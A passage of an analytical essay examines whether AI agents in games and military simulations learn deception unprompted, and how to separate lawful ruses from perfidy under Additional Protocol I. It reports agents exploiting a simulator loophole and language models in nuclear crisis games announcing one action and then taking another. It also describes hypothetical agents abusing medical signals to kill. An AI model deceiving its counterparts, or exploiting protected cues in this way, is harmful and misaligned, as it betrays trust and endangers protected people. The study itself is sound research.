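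Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure deception in two dozen games between people and Cicero. They asked the human players to mark messages that were lies, and used a program to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with each player's final moves. They counted a promise as broken even if the player had only changed their mind, so they did not have to establish intent. The program was far from perfect at reading messages, so its counts are approximate. Cicero won nearly every game but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players.

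In a separate test, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. Copies that could send meaningful messages about moves finished with about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than copies that sent random ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. So Cicero apparently wins by good tactics, even though devoted players consider persuasion and betrayal essential to the game. An agent's wins therefore may not show that it bluffs. This problem probably weakens the case for Ataraxos less, because players in Barrage bluff through their moves, and an agent can't separate its tactics from what they reveal.

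### What carries over to war

The games are strong evidence that undirected deception can arise in settings more complex than three-card poker. DeepNash misled experienced players, and Ataraxos probably did the same to the best player in the world. A combat simulator with hidden information and an opponent who reacts to what it sees creates the same conditions. Military funders have also taken an interest, with the US Office of Naval Research supporting the work on both Ataraxos and Obscuro.

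How well a particular tactic would work outside the simulator is much less certain. In Stratego, the agent trains on the same game it will later play. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator against the game's own engine by replaying 10,000 recorded games, and the two agreed on every square on every turn. Nobody can run this test on a model of a battle, because no complete record of a battle exists. An agent might therefore learn a feint that fools the simulated radar but not the real one, or discard a feint in training that would have worked.

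The rules of a game also restrain an agent in a way that law does not. The Generals.io simulator rules out illegal moves before the agent chooses. Stratego has a competition rule against endless chasing, which limits the kind of manoeuvre that DeepNash's Scout used. The Ataraxos simulator enforces that rule by checking moves against the history of the board. These agents never had to learn to obey the rules because they could not break them. By contrast, the vehicle at the checkpoint can physically display the medical marker whether or not it is entitled to.

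Finally, none of these games has anything like that marker. The rules of Stratego protect no piece from attack. The nearest equivalent is a promise of peace in Diplomacy, but the rules allow players to break it. Every bluff described above worked because the opponent misjudged strength, position or plans. To find out how readily an agent would exploit an opponent's obedience to the law, researchers would need a simulation with protected people and signs, and a simulated defender that holds fire when it sees them.

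## Judging the evidence from military simulations

Combat simulators have radar, jamming and terrain, which board games lack, and developers could add protected vehicles such as ambulances. Armed forces would also train a real agent in these simulators. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) explains that simulated enemies in today's pilot training are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand, and that learning agents could explore new tactics with few restrictions. Researchers in this field therefore tend to count unscripted tactics as a success, and often call them "emergent". The word means only that nobody scripted the behaviour, so an emergent tactic is not necessarily deceptive.

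Four questions help to pick out undirected deception:

1. Were deceptive moves on the list of actions? If an agent can choose "place decoy", the developers supplied the idea and the agent learned only when to use it.
2. Did the reward pay for misleading or hiding?
3. Did the opponent have estimates that could be wrong, and did anyone measure them? It is hard to mislead an opponent that sees everything or follows a fixed plan regardless.
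4. Was there a comparison run? A good one would train a second agent against an opponent that sees everything. If the suspicious manoeuvre still appears, it probably works for some reason other than deception.

### Surprising tactics in the air

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent called Falco used a tactic that surprised people but did not deceive anyone. In the final, on 20 August 2020, Falco flew a simulated F-16 against an instructor pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes. From the start, it manoeuvred aggressively to attack with its gun from the front, as the two aircraft flew almost straight at each other.

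Falco won mainly by aiming well. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* lists the conditions that helped it. The agent received exact data on both aircraft. Its "gun" was a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long that did damage whenever the target was inside it, so Falco never had to decide when to fire. Its developer, the small company Heron Systems, trained it for about five weeks in billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the simulation, concludes that AI agents could surpass human experts, a fair conclusion for close-range flying with perfect information. The tactic did not depend on Banger believing anything false, since he recognised it and changed his own flying in response but still lost.

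In the last fight, it was the pilot, Banger, who tried to trap the agent, Falco. Heron's agents had hit the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier rounds. Banger flew low, apparently hoping that Falco would hit the minimum again, but Heron had worked on that weakness before the final.

In training, pilots must not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire at angles above 135 degrees. The simulator used in the trials left these rules out, and both aircraft broke them routinely. But Banger said that following the rules builds habits, that he might be uncomfortable flying into such positions, and that "the AI would exploit that". So Falco may have gained from its opponent's habit of obeying rules that its own training never included. These peacetime safety rules would not apply in combat, and breaking them in the simulator was not wrong. But a simulator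 that left out the law of war would give an agent the same kind of advantage over a law-abiding enemy.

Self-play has produced other unscripted manoeuvres in the air. In *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), agents trained over three generations learned to spiral around each other and to break off and evade when in danger. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained separate policies for fighting and escaping, plus a commander that switches between them. An agent with both skills has the skills needed for a feigned retreat. But the researchers deliberately studied close combat with perfect information, so an aircraft could mislead its opponent only about what it would do next, and only if the opponent predicted badly.

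Most air combat research shares this limitation. The survey by Pierron and Lahire compares 22 studies from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them use no radar, which generally means the agent receives the opponent's position. Ten of the 22 deal with combat beyond visual range, where deception should be most useful. The survey lists only one of those ten, a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, as using both self-play and a radar that has to detect the enemy. Open research can't easily do better, because the performance of military radar is usually secret.

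Chinese researchers have done much of the long-range work in a closed simulator called WUKONG. In three of these studies, published between 2020 and 2022, aircraft can always see their opponents and need radar only to lock on and guide missiles. According to its creators, a 2024 WUKONG agent uses a wider range of tactics than the standard fighter manoeuvres. Pierron and Lahire describe that range in terms of attack, defence and energy (speed and height), and mention no baiting or feigned retreat.

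Brazilian work shows how slowly the field has moved towards the conditions that matter, such as self-play. In 2023, Dantas and colleagues expected self-play to generate new tactics, but the same three researchers still listed it as future work in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026). The agents in that paper fly two against two, starting 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, against opponents that follow rules written by experts. They choose only a heading and a speed. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training. The agents developed this behaviour without being told to cooperate, but it did not mislead anyone.

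Their reward may even have discouraged deception. For each pair of one friendly and one enemy aircraft, its main part is

(enemy's angle − own angle) / 180°

Each angle measures how far an aircraft's nose points away from the other aircraft, and the reward averages this over all the pairs. A friendly aircraft directly behind an enemy that is flying away scores +1, two aircraft flying head-on score 0, and a friendly aircraft with an enemy on its tail scores −1. An aircraft that turned its back to lure an enemy into a chase would therefore score −1 against that enemy for as long as the lure lasted, and would have to make up the lost reward later. The reward for speed would not offset this loss, because it counts only when the angle is already favourable. Developers add intermediate rewards like these to make learning faster, but rewarding an agent for looking strong also penalises it for pretending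 to be weak.

### Bait for a jammer

A reward for winning alone has no such bias. *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments* (Ganger and Leal, 2022) describes a simulated contest of radio communication and jamming in which General Dynamics researchers used such a reward. In the simpler of two scenarios, each side has a tank and a headquarters and scores by sending information from one to the other. There are three radio bands, and a message gets through only if sender and receiver use the same band and the enemy isn't jamming it. The agents learned by self-play, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and found a technique that Ganger and Leal call "bait-and-switch".

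The tank transmits on band 1 while the headquarters listens on band 2, so nothing gets through yet. The opponent can jam only one band at a time. If it jams band 1, the tank switches to band 2, and if it jams band 2, the headquarters switches to band 1. Either way, both are now on the free band, and one unit of information passes before the opponent jams that band too.

Despite its name, this pattern is probably not deception, because both sides can see the whole state of the game, including which radio is on which band. The opponent can know what is coming and still be unable to stop it, like a chess player whose king and rook are attacked by the same knight. Ganger and Leal did not measure what the opponent expected or say how often the pattern occurred.

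Ganger and Leal's more complex scenario produced behaviour that looks even more like a ruse. An aircraft transmitted on a band that the intended receiver, an underwater drone, could not pick up. An observer might take this for dummy radio traffic, which armies have long used to mislead eavesdroppers. Ganger and Leal think it most likely meant nothing. The agent lost little or nothing by wasting a move, so training did not discourage this. Their explanation is more plausible than deception because the opponent could see everything. It could be tested by blocking the useless transmissions and checking whether the agent wins less often.

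Decoys are a normal tool in cyber defence, but in simulations developers generally have to put them on the agent's action list. A simulated network usually consists of abstract machines and services, so a defending agent can't create a fake server through ordinary moves in the way that DeepNash could make a Scout look like a 10 by moving it in a certain way. The agent may learn where and when to place a decoy, but developers still designed the deception, as they did in the CyberBattleSim study.

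### Hiding and sacrifice on the ground

Some early US Army research on ground combat also gave agents the means of deception. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) mentions a simulated pursuit in which researchers gave teams of agents decoys, traps and camouflage. The paper's own experiments did not include such tools. Goecks and colleagues trained an "artificial commander" for a brigade attack across a dry riverbed, first in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II and then in OpSim, a military planning simulator. In OpSim, its actions were ordinary, such as moving, halting, firing and calling for artillery.

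The OpSim agent outperformed a commander that followed rules based on military doctrine. Its side lost an average of 0.4 units instead of about 4, and the enemy lost 8.4 instead of 5.4. The agent did this by fighting with its armoured companies and keeping weaker units out of the battle, which is sensible but not deceptive. In the StarCraft version, the reward would again have discouraged a feigned retreat, because the agent lost 10 points for falling back across the riverbed.

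Goecks and colleagues also report two behaviours that are more relevant here. In early experiments, an agent drove armoured vehicles across terrain that the designers meant to be impassable, because the simulator failed to stop them. Researchers often notice such loopholes only when they study the trained agent. The agents would also sacrifice units if this raised the total reward, and Goecks and colleagues found it difficult to balance a penalty for losses against the other goals.

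A sacrifice is deceptive only if the enemy misjudges its purpose. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021), two officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, describe a clear case of a sacrifice that was not deceptive. Two blue units had to pass a red unit blocking the way to a city. The agent sent one unit to do as much damage as possible, lost it, then destroyed the weakened defender with the other and took the city. The agents received the positions of all units, and the red unit fought what was in front of it, whereas bait would have drawn it out of the passage.

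The same thesis shows how easily a viewer can misread a replay. One red agent moved towards the upper right of the map before turning towards the city, where it usually beat a larger blue force. It won because the blue agent, which had trained against an opponent that moved at random, typically failed to shoot back in unfamiliar positions. The detour could pass for a feint, but red's victories don't show that it misled the blue agent.

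The best candidate for undirected deception in ground combat comes from a later Army study with OpSim. In *Peering Through the Fog of War*, Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for about a million simulated battles, which took two weeks on 100 parallel processes. The agent's 14 actions covered movement and fire, and its reward was based on its own losses, the enemy's losses and the distance to its objectives. By the end of training, one of its armoured companies was taking a northern route that the human plan had not used. Park, Logie and colleagues say the company took it to avoid detection and attack the enemy's artillery.

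Moving by a hidden route is a classic way of "hiding the true", and here neither the actions nor the reward mentioned hiding. But the enemy followed a plan a human had written in advance, and the paper does not report what its units detected or expected. The northern route may also have worked for another reason, such as reaching the artillery sooner. To find out, researchers could retrain the agent against an enemy that sees the whole map. If the company still went north, concealment would not be the main reason.

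Parts of this reward also discouraged feints. Units without an assigned objective lost reward whenever they moved, though a human commander might use those units for a show of force elsewhere. Park, Logie and colleagues tried letting both sides learn at once, but each side kept changing in response to the other, which made the results hard to analyse, so they reported only the battles against the fixed plan. That was a reasonable way to start, but it left out opponents that adapt to what they see, which is the condition in which bluffing arises in games.

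### When the reward pays for deception

Two other studies did reward agents for hiding or misleading. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Model Realistic Enemy Behavior for Advancing Tactical Training* (Liles, 2025), a student thesis on close-quarters combat, trained an agent to evade a scripted soldier searching a building. The agent earned 0.0005 for each step it stayed undetected and another 0.0005 if it could also see the soldier, so it could earn at most 2 over 2,000 steps. Detection ended the attempt with a penalty of 1.

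In a single room, the agent learned to find a corner outside the soldier's view and reached a reward of about 1.5, or 75% of the maximum. This is designed deception, because the entire positive reward depended on staying hidden. Liles calls the tactics emergent, and nobody did program the route to the corner. In a building with several rooms, an agent trained in the same way failed. It averaged −0.24, moved erratically near its starting point and usually got caught quickly. This shows that rewarding an agent for hiding doesn't guarantee that it learns to hide, though more training or a better method might have helped. The agent had only two million steps to learn, compared with 285 million in the Army study.

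*A Study on Reinforcement Learning Method for the Deception Behavior* (Park and Cho, 2022), from the Korea National Defense University, gives the most explicit example of designed deception. It simulates a landing by marines on one of five beaches. The enemy starts with a strength of 50% at each beach and does not know which one the marines will choose. Before the landing, the agent makes ten strikes. Each strike reduces the enemy's strength at one beach by 5 percentage points, and the enemy then usually moves 2 percentage points there from a neighbouring beach. The agent then receives a reward of between 1 and 5, with the full 5 if the enemy is weakest at the true landing beach.

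With this reward alone, Park and Cho say, the agent strikes the true beach repeatedly, which reveals the plan. They therefore added a "deception index". The simulated enemy suspects a beach if the beach's strength falls to 35% or below, or if the agent strikes it twice in a row, and its suspicion can shift as the strikes continue. The agent loses 15 points if the enemy's final guess is right and gains 15 if it is wrong. Misleading the enemy therefore counts for at least three times as much as weakening the beach.

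After 150,000 rounds of training, Park and Cho compared the agent with one that chose its targets at random:

| Over 100 trials | Trained agent | Random strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy guessed the true beach | 9 times | 27 times |
| Average enemy strength left at the true beach | 35.15% | 41.72% |

The trained agent had learned to strike often at the two beaches next to the true landing site, so that the enemy moved troops from there to reinforce them. This weakened the defenses at the landing site and led the enemy to suspect a landing elsewhere. Park and Cho also applied the trained agent to the Incheon landing of 1950, where it made the simulated North Koreans expect a landing at Nampo, whereas the historical deception had pointed to Gunsan.

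This study is rare in measuring the enemy's estimate directly, but that estimate comes from a simple rule the researchers wrote, and they acknowledge that a different rule could give different results. The enemy also never learns, so the agent may have learned to exploit this rule more than to deceive in general.

In the version without the index, the agent had nothing to gain from deceiving. The enemy's reinforcements followed the strikes, whatever the enemy believed about the landing, and the simulation ended before the landing took place. The result therefore doesn't show that agents deceive only when they are rewarded directly for it. If a wrong guess had sent the enemy's reserves to the wrong beach, and the reward had depended on whether the marines got ashore, the agent might well have learned to fake an attack without any index.

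### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can mislead more directly, by announcing one thing and doing another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had several leading models play rival powers in simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its action, which let its rivals judge how far to trust it.

Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini, which Payne describes as a bold strategy of unpredictability. Consistency sometimes varied widely within games. Once a crisis had turned nuclear, 70% of Claude's mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns announcing tough action and then holding back, but on the final turn it launched an expanded nuclear campaign.

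This looks like the repeated-game strategy of building up a record to exploit it later. But a player who knows the game is ending has no reputation left to protect, which could also explain the behavior on the last turn. Hiding the number of turns from the models would help separate the two explanations. A mismatch is also not always deception, because a rival that has learned to discount Gemini's announcements may still predict its next move fairly accurately. Payne collected the rivals' ratings of each model's credibility, which come closer to measuring belief, but they measure general trust rather than expectations about the next move.

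The larger problem is that these general-purpose models can't have learned to bluff by winning this game, because they hadn't trained by playing it thousands of times. They had learned from human writing, including histories of the Cold War, works on strategy and thrillers in which leaders bluff. Their training text must also contain many discussions of the ideas in *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling's 1966 book on the use of threats, which Payne's title echoes. The language models that competed for contracts in Ying and colleagues' study had similar training, and made false claims in most sessions before they had any experience of the contest.

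Developers also use reinforcement learning on such models, usually for other tasks, so training text may not be the only source of deception. To separate the two, researchers could record how often a model's announcements match its actions, train it on the crisis game with a reward only for winning, and then measure again. If the match rate fell and rivals predicted the model's actions less accurately, the model would have learned to mislead from being rewarded for winning.

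Some critics object that crisis games of this kind are poor evidence of how a model, or a government that took its advice, would behave in a real crisis. This is a strong objection. A model in such a game writes about a fictional emergency and may produce what usually happens in stories about one. The rules also affect the outcome. After GPT-5.2 chose its expanded campaign, a game mechanism for accidents turned the choice into full strategic nuclear war, which the model had not selected. Payne's percentages are therefore not a sound basis for forecasting how often a real system would fail to do what it announced. But the record of the game is enough to show that these models can produce announcements that don't match their actions, and that they can do so over many turns.

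### How much of the record is undirected deception

Here are the answers to the four questions for the studies that give enough detail to judge. "Not measured" means that the study reports no measurement of what the opponent believed or expected.

| Study | Deceptive moves on the action list? | Reward for misleading or hiding? | Opponent's estimates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, as told by Aviation Week | No | None reported | Human pilot; not measured | None for the tactic |
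| Dantas and colleagues (2026) | No | No | Scripted opponents; not measured | Team and individual rewards, informally |
| Ganger and Leal | No | No | Opponent saw everything; not measured | Win rate against a scripted agent |
| Goecks and colleagues | No | No | Mostly scripted opponents; not measured | Human, random and rule-based commanders |
| Cannon and Goericke | No | No | Opponent's units in full view; not measured | Several kinds of opponent |
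| Park, Logie and colleagues | No | No | Opponent followed a written plan; not measured | Human plan |
| Liles | No | Yes | Scripted search; only detection recorded | One room and several rooms |
| Park and Cho | No | Yes | Simple rule; measured | Random strikes, and no deception index |
| Payne | Yes, in effect: announcements could be false | No training on the game | Rivals rated credibility | Different models |

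None of these studies demonstrates undirected deception. The northern route in OpSim comes closest, since nobody asked for concealment and the agent may have benefited from it, but there is no evidence of what the enemy believed. The "bait-and-switch" against the jammer can be explained without deception. Deception is clear in the Korean landing, but the developers rewarded it. No agent here learned a feigned retreat, and several of the reward functions would have penalized one. The evidence from Stratego is much stronger, even though a board game is much less like war than these simulations are.

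Only Park and Cho removed a possible cause of the deception to see whether the behaviour changed. The other comparisons mostly measure whether the agent wins more or learns better, because the researchers were trying to build good agents. These comparisons therefore don't show that military agents rarely deceive. Most of the simulations also lacked one or more of the conditions that make bluffing worthwhile in poker: something to hide, an opponent that reacts to what it sees, and a reward that leaves the agent free to look weak for a while. Classified programmes may have better simulators and better evidence.

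None of these studies reports unlawful deception, in which an agent abuses a protected cue, but none describes a simulator that contains such a cue. The agent in OpSim could not paint a red cross on a vehicle, and its enemy had no rule about holding fire. But the agent's predecessor drove across impassable ground as soon as the simulator allowed it, and nothing in the training would have made it treat a protective emblem differently.

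## Sorting lawful ruses from perfidy

A reviewer who finds a deceptive tactic in a simulation has to work out whether a real force could lawfully use it. Most of the relevant law is in Articles 37 to 39 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Article 37 permits ruses but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Article 38 covers the red cross and other protective emblems, and Article 39 covers the flags, insignia and uniforms of neutral states and the enemy.

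Article 37 lists four examples of perfidy: pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and using signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state to feign protected status. It also lists examples of ruses, such as camouflage and decoys. An agent may well find a tactic that is on neither list, so a reviewer needs a procedure that works from the definitions:

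1. Look at what the agent displayed or transmitted. If it had no right to use a red cross, a medical signal, a flag of truce or the UN emblem, the tactic is unlawful whatever happened next. The same goes for neutral flags and uniforms, with exceptions for spying and for ships.
2. If the agent used the enemy's own flags, insignia or uniforms, check whether it did so during an attack. That is unlawful. Outside an attack, the answer depends partly on the country.
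3. Work out what the enemy had to believe for the tactic to succeed. If the belief was only about strength, position, plans or which side a unit belonged to, the tactic is a ruse, provided it breaks no other rule. If the enemy had to believe that the law of war protected someone, go on.
4. Check whether that belief led to anyone's death, injury or capture. If it did, and someone intended the betrayal, the tactic is perfidy.

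The last two steps condense four conditions from *Perfidy and ruses of war* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online guide to the law on cyber operations. One condition is intention, and it is hard to say whose intention counts when an agent found the tactic by itself.

### What the enemy has to believe

The reviewer looks for a protected cue, meaning any sign, signal or conduct that leads an enemy to hold fire because the law protects whoever shows it. An enemy who holds fire for some other reason, such as mistaking an armed drone for a bird, has not relied on the law. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, see no legal bar to disguising an armed drone as a bird, because the law of war gives birds no special protection.

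A feigned retreat is lawful for a similar reason. Under the US Army and Marine Corps handbook on the law of land warfare, *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, so an enemy who chases them into an ambush, or lets them go, isn't obeying any rule that protects them. The handbook's list of lawful ruses also includes feigned attacks, dummy equipment, false messages and small forces that pose as large ones. DeepNash's bluff of passing off a Scout as a 10 would fit easily on that list.

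The list of lawful ruses also includes using enemy codes and passwords, because armies should expect their opponents to try this. That makes one example in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) hard to accept. Akkuş suggests that it would be perfidy to use a faked video of a commander to send the commander's own troops to a place where the enemy can kill or capture them. But those troops believe they are following orders, which has nothing to do with legal protection. Akkuş's other examples are more convincing, because a faked video of a unit surrendering or of a medical evacuation does exploit a protected cue if an attack follows.

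### Why the law singles out this belief

In a 2020 article on perfidy in cyberspace, Price gives the ban two purposes. One is to let wars end short of annihilation, since nobody would accept a surrender if surrenders were often traps. The other, which Price considers more important, is to protect people whom soldiers may not attack. Soldiers can more safely spare civilians and the wounded if the law forbids the enemy to exploit that restraint.

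As the checkpoint example showed, enough false markers can lead a defender to fire on real ambulances. Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, fears that even one act of perfidy can permanently end humanitarian dealings between enemies. Armies try to prevent this. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* generally requires American troops to keep respecting flags of truce after isolated abuses, unless a senior commander orders otherwise.

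Distinguishing lawful ruses from perfidy matters more when defences are automated. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits humanitarian transponder codes. The defender's software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill defenders. An enemy gains more by faking medical signals when a military's systems reliably respect them, and it can copy a trick that works across a whole fleet. If the law allowed this, states would have a strong reason to make their systems ignore such signals.

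### Why perfidy needs a victim and emblem misuse does not

As Henderson and colleagues point out, Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing people by perfidious means, but not destroying a building or a car by the same means. Article 38 prohibits the false display of a protected emblem, whatever the result.

In the checkpoint example, the side using the armed vehicle breaks Article 38 as soon as the vehicle shows the medical marker. If the vehicle drives through and harms nobody, that side has not broken the ban on perfidy, even if the vehicle then blows up an empty fuel depot. If the vehicle opens fire on the guards who let it pass and kills one, the side has broken both rules, assuming that someone intended the betrayal.

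This difference is justified. A red cross on a vehicle has one lawful meaning, so a complete ban on false ones leaves armies with plenty of other ways to deceive. Other signs of protection are much less distinct. Civilians wear no emblem, as Price notes, so the rule on perfidy has to cover many kinds of appearance and conduct. A ban on every false appearance of protection would also outlaw some acts that the law now tolerates. According to the American handbook, soldiers may play dead to avoid capture, and the law of war does not forbid spies to pose as civilians, though the enemy may punish them under its own law.

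The strict rule also covers electronic signals. Article 18 of the Protocol reserves certain signals for medical units and transports, so an agent that falsely transmits one of them breaks the law. How the rule applies to other digital identifiers is less clear. Price reports that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, could not agree on whether sending an email from a false Red Cross address counts as misusing the emblem.

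An act can be perfidy even if the person killed is not the person who was deceived. In an example from the same manual, a unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a certain place some days later, then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept the surrender. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them. A reviewer therefore has to trace the consequences of a deception beyond the sensor or unit that the agent fooled. The American handbook also requires a close link in time between the treachery and the killing, so a long chain of events could fall outside the American rule.

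A false surrender followed by an attack in which every shot misses is not prohibited perfidy, though using a white flag to stage it is still unlawful. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) argues for punishing the attempt as well, to strengthen deterrence. Reviewers of simulations have even more reason to disregard the lack of a victim, because a tactic that hurts nobody in one run may kill someone in the next. They should judge the tactic by what happens when it works.

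### Where states and lawyers disagree

The sharpest dispute is over whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. The Protocol's ban does, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, does too. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and its Defense Department's manual limits the ban to killing and wounding, but the US rule for trying perfidy before military commissions, which Price quotes, does mention capture. Israel, also outside the Protocol, disputes how much harm the ban requires as well, according to the Lieber Institute article. The statute of the International Criminal Court leaves capture out, as the legal reference service Case Matrix Network notes.

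Colombia's government once used a white helicopter and a cover story about a humanitarian organisation to recover hostages from FARC rebels. It also captured rebel leaders in the operation. Taking prisoners this way may be perfidy on the ICRC's view, but it isn't on the narrower American view.

Courts have done little to settle such questions. Perfidy has been a codified war crime since 1907, but the textbook chapter *Ruses and Perfidy* says prosecutions are rare, and Case Matrix Network reports no international case law on treacherous killing or wounding. Reviewers therefore rely heavily on military manuals and scholars.

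**Enemy signs.** Article 39 bans the use of enemy flags, insignia and uniforms during attacks or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". This is broad enough to cover an agent that puts enemy markings on a supply vehicle to get it past a checkpoint. The American reading is narrower. Under *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C*, soldiers may not fight in enemy uniform, but they may wear one to gather intelligence or avoid detection. Fighting in enemy uniform is unlawful but is not perfidy, because a soldier deceived by the uniform relies on trust between comrades rather than on the law of war.

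A warship may sail under a false flag, even a neutral one, if it raises its own before opening fire. It may not pose as a hospital ship, a passenger ship carrying civilians or a vessel on a humanitarian mission, and it commits perfidy if it launches a deadly attack while faking distress or surrender. In 1941 the Australian warship Sydney came so close to the disguised German raider Kormoran that it lost its advantage and then the battle. Henderson and colleagues note that a 2009 inquiry found no evidence for the decades-old suspicion that Kormoran had faked a surrender or a medical emergency. Lawyers disagree about false lights. Lee (2022) reports that the US Navy's handbook lists "deceptive lighting" as a ruse, while one critic calls it perfidy to attack behind lights that suggest a protected vessel.

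**Aircraft and land vehicles.** Military aircraft may not use false flags, and most manuals require them to carry national and military markings when they attack. Land vehicles need no markings but may not carry false ones. The agent in the checkpoint example can therefore lawfully approach in an unmarked vehicle.

The treaty rules written for civil wars do not mention perfidy. The ICRC holds that customary law forbids it there too, and the International Criminal Court's statute makes treacherous killing and wounding a crime in both international and internal conflicts. But Henderson and colleagues call the question "not entirely settled". A developer whose agent might be used in both kinds of conflict would be wise to assume that the ban applies in both.

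### A disputed attack by an unmarked aircraft

On 2 September 2025 a US aircraft attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was smuggling drugs. Eleven people died, two of them in a second strike on the wreckage. The aircraft reportedly looked civilian and carried its weapons internally, but its transponder broadcast a military identity. Human Rights Watch's *New questions on September US boat strike* (2026) treats the killings as unlawful executions outside any war. It adds that even if the government were right that there was a war, a disguised aircraft would have raised the further problem of perfidy.

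In a 2026 analysis, Just Security agreed that there was no war and that the strike was unlawful. It concluded that the strike would not have been perfidy even in wartime, mainly because perfidy requires an intent to gain a military advantage from the false claim to protection. The boat apparently could not escape or shoot back, so the disguise would have given the attackers no advantage. *Perfidious planes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that a force posing as civilian would be unlikely to broadcast a military code. It also cites an earlier newspaper report that the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft and turned back.

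These are reasonable arguments, but they rest on guesses about what the planners wanted, and key details are still secret. Just Security's second reason is weaker. It is that the ban arguably does not apply if the target was the boat and its cargo, even though the people aboard were almost certain to be killed or injured. Reviewers should not rely on this reading, because it would let a force approach in disguise and kill everyone in a vehicle, as long as it named the vehicle as the target.

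A simulation makes it much easier to tell whether a disguise gave an advantage, because the reviewer can run the same attack with and without the disguise. The checkpoint vehicle gets through far more often with the medical marker than without it, so the marker does give an advantage, although this comparison does not establish intent.

Just Security also says the aircraft might have broken the separate rule on markings if the law of war had applied. A reviewer who rules out perfidy still has to check such rules. The New York Times' *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* reports that the US military has since switched to recognisable aircraft for these strikes.

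### Tactics an agent might find

The table applies the procedure to eleven tactics, assuming a war between states and an intention to deceive. Wherever the table gives death or injury as the condition for perfidy, capture also meets the condition under the Protocol, but not in the United States' view.

| Tactic | Deciding fact | Result | Do lawyers divide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feint | The enemy misjudges where the real attack will come | Lawful ruse | No |
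| Dummy position | The enemy expects troops or weapons there | Lawful ruse, unless the dummy carries a protective emblem | No |
| False radio traffic | The messages concern military matters, not surrender or medical help | Lawful ruse | No |
| Feigned retreat | Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets | Lawful ruse | No |
| Feigned surrender | The enemy must spare anyone who surrenders | Perfidy if the attack that follows kills or injures someone | Only over capture |
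| Feigned damage or incapacity | The enemy may hold fire because the crew seem wounded, or only because the vehicle seems useless | Lawful as a means of escape; perfidy if the agent kills or injures someone who was sparing the wounded | Only over capture |
| False medical transponder code | The law reserves the signal for medical units | Unlawful at once; also perfidy if it leads to death or injury | **Yes**, if the code deceived only a machine |
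| Civilian appearance before an attack | The force may or may not have posed as civilian in order to kill | Perfidy if it did and someone dies or suffers injury | **Yes**, over intent and over attacks aimed at objects |
| Enemy identification code | A code is not a flag, emblem or uniform | Lawful ruse under the American handbook | **Yes**, if the agent also shows enemy markings outside combat |
| False distress call at sea | Other ships must help the shipwrecked | Perfidy if the sender then attacks and kills or injures someone | Only over capture |
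| False lights on a warship | The lights may or may not suggest a protected vessel | Ruse for the US Navy, perfidy for a critic if an attack follows | **Yes** |

### Changing one fact

Suppose an agent has learned to pull its vehicles back so that the enemy follows them into an ambush. This feigned retreat is lawful. In a later run, one of the vehicles also shows a white flag, and the ambush kills several soldiers who come forward to accept a surrender. The movements, the shooting and the agent's reward may be the same as before, but this time the enemy came forward because it believed it had to spare people who were giving up. The tactic is perfidy if there was intent to betray that belief.

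A lawful ruse can also become perfidy because of what follows the deception. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* allows an aircrew to feign a loss of control so that the enemy stops shooting and the crew can escape. But if the pursuing pilot breaks off because the crew seem badly wounded, and the aircraft then recovers and shoots the pursuer down, killing the pilot, the same manoeuvre has become a means of perfidy. An agent rewarded for surviving and for destroying enemy aircraft might learn the escape first. Further training would then tend to add the kill, because a pursuer who has just turned away is an easy target.

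## Applying the law when no person ordered the deception

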